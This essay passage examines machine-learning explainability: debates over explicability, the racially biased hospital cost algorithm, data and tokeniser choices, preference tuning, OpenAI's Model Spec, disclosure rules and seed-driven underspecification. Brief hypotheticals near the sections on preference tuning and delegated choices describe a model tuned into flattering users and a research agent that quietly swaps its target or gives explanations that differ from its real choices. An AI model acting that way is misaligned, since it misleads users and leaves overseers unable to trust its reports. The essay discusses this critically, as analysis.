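Robbins gives the example of a loan. A person should reject a decision explained by the applicant's height and the skin colour of the neighbours, but can accept one explained by a low ratio of debt to savings. But anyone able to make these judgements could have programmed the acceptable ratios from the start. Robbins concludes that machine learning should not make any decision that requires an explanation. That rule is stricter than the law in the Austrian case, which would let the lender keep its network if it could explain the results.

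The argument fails between the second and third steps because the phrase "knowing which considerations are acceptable" changes its meaning. Someone checking an explanation has to recognise a bad reason on seeing it, while someone writing the program has to list all the good reasons in advance. A loan officer who had never thought about height would still object at once to a refusal based on it.

Even a complete list of acceptable considerations would not be enough to write the program. Everyone may agree that only income and debt should count in a loan decision, but the lender still needs to know how much debt is too much for someone earning 40. The author of the original loan program had to choose a limit of 10, perhaps by guessing. Training used past records to estimate how much extra income makes up for extra debt. A person can approve both considerations without having known that figure.

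Robbins anticipates part of this reply. If a medical model relied on eye colour, doctors might not know whether that was acceptable, but they could test it and, if it proved to be a real sign of disease, add it to an ordinary program. Machine learning would then help people discover rules that they later write down themselves. This would work for the loan network. The lender could train the network, work out its one-line rule, check that rule and discard the network. But machine learning would then have a role in a decision that needs explaining, which contradicts the fourth step.

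The eye-colour case also suggests that people cannot always recognise a bad reason. Height is easy to reject, but many considerations are neither clearly acceptable nor clearly unacceptable, and a harmless-looking one such as postcode may stand in for race. A person can also judge reasons only if there are few enough to read. When thousands of small influences produce a refusal, each may look unobjectionable on its own. Robbins's conclusion is therefore most plausible for large models whose results nobody can reduce to a short and faithful list of reasons, and the catch does not apply to smaller ones.

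### A detector that supposedly cannot cause harm

Robbins thinks some uses need no explanation, including an algorithm that listens to emergency calls and alerts the operator to a possible cardiac arrest. It was right 93% of the time, compared with 73% for human operators, and about 30 seconds faster on average. Robbins writes that the algorithm "cannot cause harm", because at worst it misses a cardiac arrest, which would have happened without it.

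This overlooks how the algorithm may change what operators do, a worry that Robbins credits to Seumas Miller in a footnote. Operators may come to believe that there is no cardiac arrest unless the algorithm reports one. Suppose 100 callers are reporting a cardiac arrest, and the two percentages are the shares that the algorithm and the operators recognise. Operators working alone would recognise 73, and operators who always followed the algorithm would recognise 93. But if the seven calls the algorithm missed were no harder for people than the rest, operators working alone would have recognised about five of them, and those five patients would be worse off because of the algorithm. If operators treated the algorithm only as an extra alarm and kept listening for themselves, they and the algorithm would together recognise about 98 of the 100.

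False alarms can do harm too, because an ambulance that answers one can't answer another call at the same time. If those 100 calls came in among 10,000, and the algorithm wrongly flagged just 2% of the others, it would raise 198 false alarms.

The service could still reasonably use the algorithm before anyone can explain its alarms, because an operator has seconds to act and, on these figures, the algorithm would find many more cardiac arrests than it would cause operators to miss. But that case depends on the benefits outweighing the harms, which somebody has to measure, and Robbins concedes that it would be very hard to establish that any algorithm carries no risk. The amount of harm also depends on how the service trains its operators, so a rule about the organisation would help patients more than an explanation of each alarm.

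The same problem affects Robbins's other medical example, an algorithm that classifies moles from photographs. Robbins says that if the algorithm labels a mole malignant, the consequence is simply a biopsy. But if it wrongly labels a cancer harmless, the patient may not get a biopsy. Robbins also points out that such an algorithm performed worse on dark skin, and that this failure of performance had nothing to do with its reasons. An explanation of one diagnosis would probably not have revealed the problem, whereas separate tests on patients with different skin colours would.

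### Trusting results without reasons

The ethicist Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors should care more about whether a diagnostic system is accurate than about whether anyone can explain it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still don't fully understand why lithium helps people with bipolar disorder. They rely on such drugs because trials have shown they work. Many convincing explanations in medicine have also turned out to be wrong, so London sees a danger in preferring a less accurate system because it comes with a plausible explanation.

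The philosopher Juan Durán has developed a general theory along these lines, called computational reliabilism. Under this theory, people are justified in believing a computer's result if the process behind it usually gives correct results, even if they can't follow that process. Evidence of reliability includes checks on the code, comparisons with known answers, tests of whether small changes upset the result, the track record of similar methods, and expert judgement. Durán also argues that opening the black box only postpones the question of trust, because people then have to trust the tool they used to open it. The activation oracles described earlier are an example, since they need checking themselves.

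Reliability is a good reason to believe a prediction, but an average can hide large differences between groups. Suppose a network judges 950 of 1,000 applicants correctly. It could be right about 98% of the 900 who belong to one group and only 68% of the 100 who belong to another. For someone in the smaller group, the 95% average is a poor guide to their own case. Tests can also measure the wrong thing, as with the pneumonia network, which was accurate on past records but unsafe for deciding whom to admit. A lender also can't fully test its refusals, because the people it turns down never get the chance to repay.

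A correct prediction may still be an unacceptable basis for a decision. A network might predict loan repayment very well from information that stands in for ethnicity, and measuring its accuracy would not reveal the problem. Durán accepts a version of this point. He and the bioethicist Karin Jongsma argued in a 2021 paper on medicine that a reliable result justifies a doctor's belief but does not by itself justify acting on it.

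In *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics* (2025), Cheon partly accepts the comparison with drugs. If trials have shown that a pill is safe and effective, and people know when to take it, nobody needs to explain its mechanism. But Cheon distinguishes relying on something from trusting someone. A driver whose car won't start is disappointed, whereas a person whose friend breaks a promise may feel betrayed. According to the account Cheon adopts, to deserve trust someone has to be competent and treat others' reliance on them as a reason to act accordingly. A machine can be competent, but only the people and institutions around it can respond to anyone's interests. When they use it to judge people, those people expect the process to be fair as well as accurate, and Cheon argues that nobody can check this if the algorithm is opaque.

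The last claim is too strong, because a regulator can change an applicant's postcode, rerun an opaque network and learn something about its fairness. But the distinction explains why the drug comparison works better for diagnosis than for lending. A patient and a doctor usually both want the diagnosis to be right. A lender can profit from a policy that is accurate on average but treats some applicants unfairly, so applicants have more reason to ask for its grounds.

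### Whether people meet the same standard

Another objection is that people are opaque too. In 2019 John Zerilli and colleagues argued that those who demand transparency from algorithms often apply a double standard, because human decisions also have serious transparency problems. The photograph experiments, in which people defended choices they had never made, support this. A loan officer who refuses someone on a hunch may later give a respectable reason and sincerely believe it.

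The philosopher Uwe Peters replies that an expert's hunches are not opaque in the same way. Doctors and loan officers absorb the norms of their profession during training, and can follow these norms even when they can't report them. An investigator can often find the reasons for a hunch by studying how the profession works. This argument is convincing for judgements that follow the training, but much less so for a prejudice that a loan officer picked up elsewhere, which is the kind of reason an applicant would most want to expose.

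A better reply is that giving a reason commits a person to it, even if the reason is a rationalisation. If a loan officer tells an applicant that the bank refuses anyone who has changed jobs in the past year, a colleague can ask why last week's applicant, who had also just changed jobs, got a loan. The officer then has to apply the rule consistently, find a relevant difference or admit a mistake. An explanation that a separate program produces for one output commits nobody unless the lender agrees to stand by it.

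A faulty network can also do harm on a larger scale than a prejudiced officer. One officer may affect hundreds of applicants, but those applicants can try another branch. If the bank uses one network everywhere, they will meet the same fault at every branch.

In one way, networks are easier to question than people. The lender can submit the same application a thousand times with one detail changed, and earlier versions won't affect the network's answer, which is impossible with a loan officer. It is therefore reasonable to ask for more counterfactual information about a network's decisions than about a person's. The charge of a double standard is fair against anyone who demands a complete account of how a decision was made, since no human decision-maker could give one, but it has little force against the more modest explanation that EU law requires.

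### A duty that other duties can outweigh

Cheon takes a middle position between always requiring explicability and abandoning it, treating it as a prima facie duty, one that holds unless a weightier duty overrides it in a particular case. The four principles of bioethics usually have the same status. When a doctor's duty to respect a patient's wishes conflicts with the duty to prevent harm, the doctor may have to override one of them, but needs a good reason. Cheon limits the duty of explicability to morally significant uses, especially those that assess people's abilities or character in ways that affect their lives. The duty falls on developers, on the organisations that commission and supervise a system, and on regulators.

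Cheon also disagrees with Robbins about who should receive the explanation. Robbins thinks it should go to the person using the algorithm, such as the loan officer, because the purpose of an explanation is control and an applicant can't judge whether a given ratio of debt to income justifies a refusal. Cheon replies that loan officers need explanations to make their own informed decisions, and applicants need them to know whether their trust is warranted. An explanation may not give applicants everything they need to judge a decision, but they can't judge it without one. The applicant with debts of 18, for example, needs no expertise in lending to notice that the lender has counted a loan she has already repaid. The AI Act reflects both purposes, with Article 13 for the organisations that use a system and Article 86 for the people affected.

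In discussing skin cancer, Robbins and Cheon disagree more about what the word "explicability" covers than about what a doctor should know. Robbins sees no need for an algorithm to explain why it classifies a mole as malignant, because doctors find it hard to explain their own judgments about moles. Cheon doubts that doctors can answer to their patients for accepting a diagnosis if they don't understand the algorithm or know when to rely on it. But much of what Cheon's doctor lacks is information about the algorithm's abilities and limits, such as how it performs on dark skin. Robbins agrees that information about a model's training data and test results can help people decide where to use it, but doesn't count this as explicability.

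Cheon lists several values that can outweigh the duty. Accuracy may matter more in diagnosis, and in granting this Cheon accepts much of London's argument. In an emergency, an explanation may take too long. Cheon also suggests that explanations could reveal private information about a job applicant, and that simple models may rely on inputs closely correlated with race or gender. These last two reasons are weaker. Telling people how their own data was used seldom invades their privacy, though the Viennese expert's list of other people's scores might well have invaded the privacy of the people listed. Complex models can also rely on inputs correlated with race or gender, and it is harder to notice when they do.

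The obvious weakness of the proposal is that Cheon gives no method for weighing these values and leaves the weighing to judgement in each context. A company can nearly always say that its opaque model is more accurate. Cheon adds that a trade-off is legitimate only if the people affected accept it, but people who need a loan or a job can rarely refuse.

Even so, treating explicability as a default duty puts the burden of proof on whoever uses an opaque model. A lender has to show that its opaque network brings a benefit important enough to justify the opacity, and an applicant doesn't have to show that the network is unfair. An emergency service could meet this burden with test results for its cardiac-arrest detector, provided that it also measured the false alarms and the effect on operators. A lender working from a table of incomes and debts would find it much harder, because readable models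 are often about as accurate on such data.

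## Data, preprocessing and tuning: the choices people can be questioned about

A lender that uses an opaque network can still answer many questions about it, because its staff decided what the network should predict, which records it would learn from and where to set the cutoff. In *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Mittelstadt separates questions about how a model works from questions about how people design, test and govern it, and uses "transparency" only for the second group, whereas Lipton used the word for readable models. Mittelstadt adds that investigators need evidence, such as datasets and logs, which somebody has to keep during the work.

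### Choosing the target

Before training starts, someone has to decide what the network will predict. The lender's managers want good customers, but their records have no column for that, so they have to choose a definition. They could use "repaid in full", "never more than 90 days late" or "earned us a profit". A borrower who pays four months late and owes large fees is bad by the second definition and may be excellent by the third.

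The training code shows which column the team used as the target, and a careful team also writes down why. An inspector can ask what the managers really wanted and which people the chosen column misrepresents. The first question in *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application*, which concerns hospital models, is whether the target is an appropriate stand-in for patients' outcomes or needs, and it comes from a case in which the target was a poor one.

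### The hospital algorithm that predicted costs

Many US hospitals use commercial software to choose patients for programmes that give the sickest extra nurses and appointments. By industry estimates, hospitals and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used. At the hospital studied, a risk score above the 97th percentile automatically put a patient forward for the programme, and a score above the 55th prompted the patient's doctor to consider enrolment.

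The team had scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, along with their diagnoses, test results and bills. Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. The software did not use race as an input.

Its developers had trained it to predict each patient's medical costs for the following year, as a stand-in for medical need, and its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport and working hours, and to discrimination and mistrust, all of which can reduce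 the care people receive. Accurate predictions of cost therefore underestimated how ill Black patients were, and an inspector who only compared predicted costs with actual costs would have missed this.

To measure the effect, the team simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. The share of automatically selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The team then trained three models of its own that differed only in their target. Each row below describes the patients with the top 3% of scores.

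| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three targets are defensible, and the models differ only modestly in how much cost or illness they capture, but the share of Black patients nearly doubles from the first model to the last.

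Doctors had the final say on most patients, but they corrected little of this. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing the ones with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined health with cost. With the inputs and training process unchanged, the new target reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

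Finding and fixing the fault did not require reading the model's internals, so the same method would work on a deep network. The method did require the inputs, the scores, the later outcomes and knowledge of the target, and few outsiders get all four. Developers could also look for such a fault earlier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a measure of how the data for two groups differ. For high-risk patients, the measure showed a clear gap between Black and White patients when the target was total cost, and no significant gap when the target was chronic conditions.

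### Collecting and labelling the data

The lender's data team decides which records to use, but most existing records are of people who got loans. A list of sources, dates and exclusions lets an inspector ask who is missing. If anyone can measure the network's error rate for those people, the result shows whether their absence matters.

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that extra inputs can make a model worse when its target is a stand-in for the outcome of interest, though teams often assume they can only help. Courts want to predict crime, for instance, but their records show arrests. Suppose two people each have four past arrests. Police catch half of all offences in the first person's neighbourhood and a fifth in the second's, so the first has committed 8 offences and the second 20. If each person's future total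 falls halfway between their past total and 10, the first will commit 9 more offences and the second 15. The first can then expect 4.5 arrests and the second only 3. A model that uses only past arrests will at least treat the two alike. Adding the neighbourhood will improve its predictions of arrests, but it will then rank the less frequent offender as the greater risk.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues found the same effect in an artificial version of the hospital data that Obermeyer's team released. They trained two models to predict costs, one with 150 inputs and the other with 128, leaving out past costs and demographic details, including race. The smaller model found more of the high-need patients at every programme size, and more Black patients.

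Leaving race out isn't always the fairer choice, though. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* concerns a disease for which family history matters but was recorded less completely for Black participants. An algorithm without race underestimated their risk. Including race raised their share of the higher-risk half from 66.1% to 74.4%. An inspector therefore has to ask why an input was included or left out, because neither choice is a fault by itself.

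Some data comes without the answers a network is meant to learn, so people have to label it. Radiologists might outline tumours on scans, following written instructions. If three of them vote and the team keeps only the majority decision, a two-to-one vote looks the same as a unanimous one, so an inspector has good reason to ask for the individual votes as well as the instructions. The inspector can also have other specialists relabel a sample. Relabelling matters because a network will copy a mistake that the labellers make consistently, and the copied mistake will count as correct in a test that uses the same labels.

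### Cleaning and filtering

Engineers usually clean data with short scripts, which are ordinary source code that anyone can read. Small decisions in these scripts can have large effects. In the pneumonia records, somebody had entered every normal heart rate as zero. If the lender also enters zero when the income box is blank, an applicant who earns 40 and owes 10 but skipped the question will appear to have no income. The loan network's first hidden unit will then output zero, and the network will refuse the applicant, whose score should have been 11.2.

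Developers of language models filter more web text than they could read. For a dataset called C4, Google's engineers deleted every page that contained a word from a public list of obscenities and sexual terms. In 2021 Jesse Dodge and colleagues found that the list had removed about 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with about 6% in White-aligned English. They needed only the list and the original pages. If a developer deletes the rejected text and keeps no sample, nobody can run the same check on its filter.

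### Turning text into tokens

A language model takes numbers as input, so a separate program, the tokeniser, first cuts the text into tokens and gives each one a number. To build the list of tokens, engineers commonly count pairs of neighbouring symbols in sample text, merge the most common pair into a new symbol, and repeat until the list reaches a size they have chosen.

Suppose the sample consists of the words "debt", "debts", "debtor" and "debit". The letters d and e occur together four times, so they are merged into "de". Then "de" and b are merged into "deb", which also occurs four times, and "deb" and t into "debt", which occurs three times. If the engineers stop there, "debt" is a single token, while "debit" is three: "deb", "i" and "t". The model receives one number for "debt" instead of its letters, which helps explain why language models have had trouble counting the letters in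 words.

The sample text also determines which languages the tokeniser handles efficiently. Aleksandar Petrov and colleagues reported in 2023 that the same text could need up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. People using a language that needs more tokens fill the model's limited working space sooner, and pay more for the same content if they are charged by the token. The list of tokens is readable, unlike the weights, and anyone with the tokeniser can make these comparisons without running the network.

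### Architecture and training settings

Engineers decide how many layers the network has, how far each correction moves the weights and when training stops. They mostly choose by trying several versions and keeping the one that does best. A configuration file and a log can record all of this, including the random starting values, but engineers often keep no record of the versions they rejected.

An inspector should ask about the versions of a model that were trained and rejected. Suppose a team trains 20 versions, each of which would judge 90% of future applicants correctly, and compares them on the same 400 past applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the best version will score nearly 93% on average through luck alone. A lender that publishes this score will overstate how well the model will do on future applicants. It can get a fairer estimate by testing the chosen version on records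 that played no part in the choice.

### Tuning on people's preferences

After its first training, a language model continues text, and developers tune it further to make it a useful assistant. In one common method, raters see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to score answers so that the ones raters picked tend to score higher. Under the usual formula, if one answer scores a point higher than the other, there is a 73% chance that a rater would prefer it. Developers then train the language model further, adjusting its weights to make it more likely to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

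The company writes the raters' instructions, and the raters interpret them. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI used about 40 contractors, who agreed with one another about 73% of the time. An inspector can ask who the raters were, what instructions they were given and where they disagreed. If the raters tended to favour answers that flattered them, the finished model will probably flatter its users. A tester can check for this by asking the model the same question several times, stating a different opinion each time.

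### OpenAI's Model Spec as a written target

Because thousands of comparisons are hard to read as a policy, some companies also write down how they want a model to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (29 October 2026) announced a new version of its Model Spec, built around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by OpenAI and the developer.

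The rules also have ranks. Root-level rules come only from the Spec, and neither developers nor users can override them. Users can override user-level principles by saying so, and context alone can override a guideline. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and noticed that the principle about controlling and communicating side effects had moved from root level to user level. People can now ask OpenAI why it moved that principle and what it expects to happen when a user overrides it.

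Parts of the Spec are precise enough to test. It allows a model to warn a user that they may regret sending an angry email, but not to treat that predicted regret as the user's own decision. A tester could ask the model to send such an email a hundred times and count how often it warns, refuses or sends it. But Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have answers nobody would dispute, so they don't show what OpenAI wants when its values conflict. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) note in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that developers have little independent guidance on writing such documents, and list eight open problems.

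OpenAI's Model Spec describes the behaviour the company is aiming for. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new version and is exploring training methods that might help. When a model breaks a rule, a reader can use the Spec to establish that it did, but not whether the training was too weak or taught the model something else.

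### Setting the threshold

The last choice, the decision threshold, often belongs to the organisation that uses the model. It is also one of the easiest to question, because it may be a single number in a policy document. If a repaid loan earns the lender 10 and a default costs it 90, the lender should approve applicants whose chance of repaying is above 90%. If a default costs only 40, the threshold falls to 80%. An inspector can ask what the lender earns from a repaid loan and loses on a default, and can count how many people each threshold would refuse. The hospital's threshold, the 97th percentile, likewise reflected how many patients it was prepared to enrol automatically.

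### Kroll's "fallacy of inscrutability"

People made every choice described so far, and *The fallacy of inscrutability* (Kroll, 2018) concludes from this that no system is wholly inscrutable. People build software for a purpose, and before they use it they decide that it is good enough for that purpose. They must have some reason for thinking so, which others could examine. If outsiders can't examine it, those in charge either failed to record it or won't disclose it. Opacity is then a choice, and critics who blame the technology let its owners escape responsibility.

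Kroll describes two ways to understand a system. Intensional understanding comes from the design: who set the requirements, what alternatives they rejected and why, and how they know that the system meets the requirements. Extensional understanding comes from measuring inputs, outputs and consequences. Advertising companies, for example, may be unable to say why someone saw a particular advertisement, but they measure clicks closely because their income depends on them. Kroll argues that they could explain these choices too if they had designed their systems to do so.

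Kroll accepts that learned systems are generally hard to understand mechanically. But when a company applies machine learning to whatever data it has, without deciding what the result should capture, Kroll considers that difficulty a choice, "perhaps one born of laziness". If the system proves inadequate, Kroll would call its use malpractice. Kroll also doubts that explaining single decisions is a remedy, because such explanations miss effects on whole groups. The hospital software supports this doubt. A patient told that a low score came from low past costs would have had a true and reasonable-sounding explanation, but no hint of the problem.

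But knowing what a system is for doesn't tell anyone what it has learned. Kroll says that reviewers should reject a credit model that relies on the quality of applicants' clothes, since nice clothes don't make anyone creditworthy. That is easy if "clothing" is a column in a table. If the lender instead trains a network on video interviews, the network could learn to judge applicants' clothes from the pixels, even though no design document mentions clothing and the team would have forbidden its use. The team could answer all of Kroll's questions about the design honestly and still not know that the network relies on clothing. The pneumonia networks had a sensible target and high accuracy, but they had also learned a pattern that would have been dangerous in use.

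Kroll's answer would be to test the system. A tester could film the same applicants in different clothes, but would first have to think that clothes might matter. Kroll concedes that audits aren't guaranteed to uncover a system's whole mechanism, and that methods for testing machine learning from the inside are far from settled. Kroll also cites aviation as proof that complex systems can come with robust guarantees, but under DO-178C, the aviation software standard, engineers derive the code from the requirements and trace it back to them, which nobody can do with a model's weights.

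The argument is sound about responsibility. A lender that decided to use a network can't defend itself by saying that nobody understands it, and shouldn't use it without evidence that it works. But the argument overstates what people can know about these systems. Kroll's summary states that a system's mechanisms "can always be examined and explained", but researchers can't yet do this for any large language model. Even if a company discloses everything it knows, the model may remain opaque to both the inspector and the company.

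### What developers have to disclose

Kroll's questions need written answers, and researchers have proposed standard forms for them. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues suggested that every dataset should have a datasheet, as electronic components do, stating why people created it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it and which uses to avoid. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents that give a model's intended uses and its performance for different groups. Both forms depend on someone choosing the right measure. A model card for the hospital software might have correctly reported that the software predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients, even though cost was the wrong measure.

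The EU's AI Act makes much of this compulsory for high-risk systems. Annex IV requires developers to document their main design choices and the reasons and assumptions behind them, what they designed the system to optimise, where the data came from, and how they labelled and cleaned it. A developer in the hospital case would have had to write down that its software optimised for cost. The documents are for regulators, not the public, and most developers have until December 2027 to prepare them because the high-risk rules were postponed.

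Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have had separate duties since August 2025. They must keep similar documentation for regulators, although free and open-source models are largely exempt unless they pose a systemic risk. They must also publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's template asks them to name large public datasets, list the top 10% of web domains by the amount of content they took, and disclose whether they used customers' data or text from other models. A newspaper can learn from the summary that a developer probably used its site, but not which articles remained after filtering.

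California's training-data law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers who offer generative AI to Californians must post a summary of their datasets, including the sources, the approximate number of items, the dates of collection, and whether the data includes copyrighted or personal material. They must also say whether they cleaned or altered the data, and for what purpose. This last requirement covers the reasons for a choice, but the summary only has to be high-level, so developers may give those reasons in just a sentence or two.

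Aviation goes further than either. In 2024 guidance, the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, sets out a process called learning assurance, in which engineers trace requirements into data when they can't trace them into code. For a network that finds runways in camera images, they first define the conditions in which it will operate. Four kinds of weather, three levels of light and five kinds of runway make 60 combinations, and the engineers have to show that their images cover these well enough. They then test the trained network on separate data, and test it again after converting it to run on the aircraft's computer. This process can show that the network works in the listed conditions, but as with DO-178C, the guarantee weakens if the list is wrong.

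Developers of large models disclose much less than an aviation regulator would want. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, and the average fell to 40 from 58 a year earlier. The two averages aren't fully comparable, because the researchers made several indicators stricter and added four companies. Two of those four, xAI and Midjourney, scored 14 each, but the average without them would still have been only about 45. Companies were especially secretive about their training data and computation. IBM scored 95, and according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* it was the only company to describe its training data well enough for outsiders to replicate it, and to let auditors see it. IBM's score suggests that much of the secrecy elsewhere is a choice, as Kroll would expect. The scores also go out of date quickly,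 because they are based on particular models, including OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 3, which are listed in Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025).

### Choices that people hand to AI

Kroll could assume in 2018 that people had made the choices worth asking about. Even then, engineers let programs search for good training settings, and they have since delegated much more. In 2022 Anthropic described a method in which a model, guided by written principles, replaces human raters in judging which of two answers is less harmful. In 2024 Hugging Face had Meta's Llama 3 grade nearly half a million web pages for educational value, from 0 to 5, and trained a small classifier on the grades. Hugging Face then kept only the pages that the classifier scored at least 3, which reduced 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion. People wrote the grading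 instructions and chose the cutoff, but a network scored each page, and nobody can say exactly why it gave a page a particular score.

AI agents can now also carry out research tasks from start to finish. Suppose the lender's manager tells an agent to improve the repayment predictions, and overnight it tries 5,000 combinations of inputs, filters and settings. Its log may be more complete than any human team's. But a reviewer who spent ten minutes on each combination would need 833 hours, and the only record of the agent's reasons would be its own explanations, which may not match how it actually made its choices.

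The Model Spec of October 2026, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, warns against a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants, and it applies the same approach to instructions from OpenAI itself. It also tells models to flag disagreements, keep their actions legible, and treat side effects as real even in what looks like a training run. An agent that followed these rules would raise its doubts about a target with the researchers instead of quietly replacing the target. But OpenAI's models don't yet fully reflect the Spec, so the company can't cite it as evidence that an agent kept to the target it was given.

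How much of a stage people still decide depends on how many decisions it involves. Filtering, labelling and choosing settings take thousands of small decisions, and people can at best check a sample. The target, the threshold and the written rules are few enough for a person to decide, and OpenAI still describes writing the Spec as its own job. But people have started to delegate reading the rules. Mowshowitz, for example, relied partly on Claude Opus to judge whether moving the side-effects rule changed anything in practice.

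The hospital's mistake was in one of the few large choices, and someone could have prevented it by questioning that choice. The developers chose cost as the target because the data was at hand and the predictions looked accurate, and an agent told to find the patients with the greatest needs might well do the same for the same reasons. The AI Act makes no exception for design choices that an agent made, so the developer would still have to document the reasons for the target, and could do so honestly only if someone had examined that choice before approving it.

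## What the development choices leave unknown about the finished model

Suppose the lender has kept every loan record, cleaning script and setting it used to make its network, along with the reason for each choice. An inspector might hope to use this material to rebuild the network, predict how it will treat future applicants, or explain why it refused a particular one. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) similarly treats reproducibility, predictability and explainability as separate criteria for deep learning research.

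### One recipe, many models

Good records may not be enough to settle a prediction, even when a model has only two unknown numbers. In a standard model of epidemics, each infected person at first infects β others a day and stays infectious for D days, so cases grow at a rate of β − 1/D. If early cases grow at a rate of 0.2 a day, a β of 0.3 with a D of 10 fits the records, and so does a β of 0.7 with a D of 2. But 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first version, and less than 5% in the second. A computer fitting the model can return either version, depending on the guess it starts from.

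D'Amour, Heller and colleagues used this epidemic model to introduce a problem they then found throughout deep learning (*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, 2020). They call a development process underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on test data of the same kind as the training data. Those models may behave very differently on other data.

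In one experiment, researchers trained 50 image classifiers on the same photographs with the same code and settings. They changed only the random seed, the number a computer uses to generate the starting weights and the order of the examples. The classifiers averaged 75.9% correct on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions of them, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A classifier's score on the ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its score on the pixelated ones.

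Models with equal average accuracy can also disagree about individual cases. Any two of these classifiers gave different answers for about 16% of the ordinary photographs. Suppose two loan networks trained from different seeds each judge 900 of 1,000 applicants correctly, and 60 of their 100 mistakes are the same. Each network then makes 40 mistakes that the other doesn't, so they disagree about 80 applicants, and whether those people get a loan depends on the seed.

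The team found the same problem in a system that looks for diabetic eye disease. Ten versions differed only in the random start of their final training, yet their performance varied more on images from a type of camera absent from their training data than on the standard test. Their development records would be identical apart from one arbitrary number, and nobody could tell from that number which version would perform badly in a clinic that used the new camera. D'Amour and colleagues therefore recommend testing each finished model for the behaviour its users need.

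### Seeds in language models

Chance can also determine what a language model learns to do. Zhao, Qin and colleagues found in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) that on some tasks, models of the same size split into a group that succeeds and a group that fails, depending on the seed. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia, a public family of models with ten seeds at each of several sizes. On one task, continuing a repeated sequence of numbers, some of the smaller models never succeeded, but all ten models with 160 million weights did, as did all ten with 410 million.

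This suggests that the seed matters less as models grow, and two other studies support that to some extent. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) compared 50 Pythia training runs and found that most followed very similar courses, with a few outliers. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that models from different seeds become less alike partway through training, and that only the larger ones then grow more alike again. But Kimi K3.1 Pro has nearly 7,000 times as many weights as the largest Pythia model in these comparisons, and few companies could afford to train a leading model ten times just to compare the results.

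Fine-tuning an existing model (training it further on a smaller set of examples) adds more chance. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a team that repeated the same fine-tuning with different seeds. On a test of about 1,000 questions, the choice of questions gives a margin of error of 3.4 points either way. The variation between runs was about twice as large, and the team realised it had been comparing recipes on differences smaller than this. So a lender's staff might truthfully record that they chose one version because it scored four points more than another, when a second run of each could have reversed the order.

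### Rebuilding the same model

Even if the lender has also recorded the seed, running the process again on different hardware usually produces different weights, because computers round after every addition and the order of additions therefore affects the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, the result rounds back to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves it at 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8, which rounds to 101. Real machines keep more digits, but different chips add long lists of numbers in different orders, so their results differ slightly.

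Such differences can grow. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, copied a partly trained network, changed the copy slightly, and trained both in the same way. Changing a single weight early in training was enough to lead the two networks to clearly different solutions. The same change had much less effect later in training. Someone who follows a published recipe on other hardware may therefore get a different model from the original, though perhaps one with the same test score.

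Making training repeatable takes substantial resources, but the causes of variation are understood. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) cites the US Software Engineering Institute's view that people often overstate the difficulty, since careful control of random seeds and parallel calculations can make training repeatable. But the results generally repeat only on the same kind of machine with the same version of the software.

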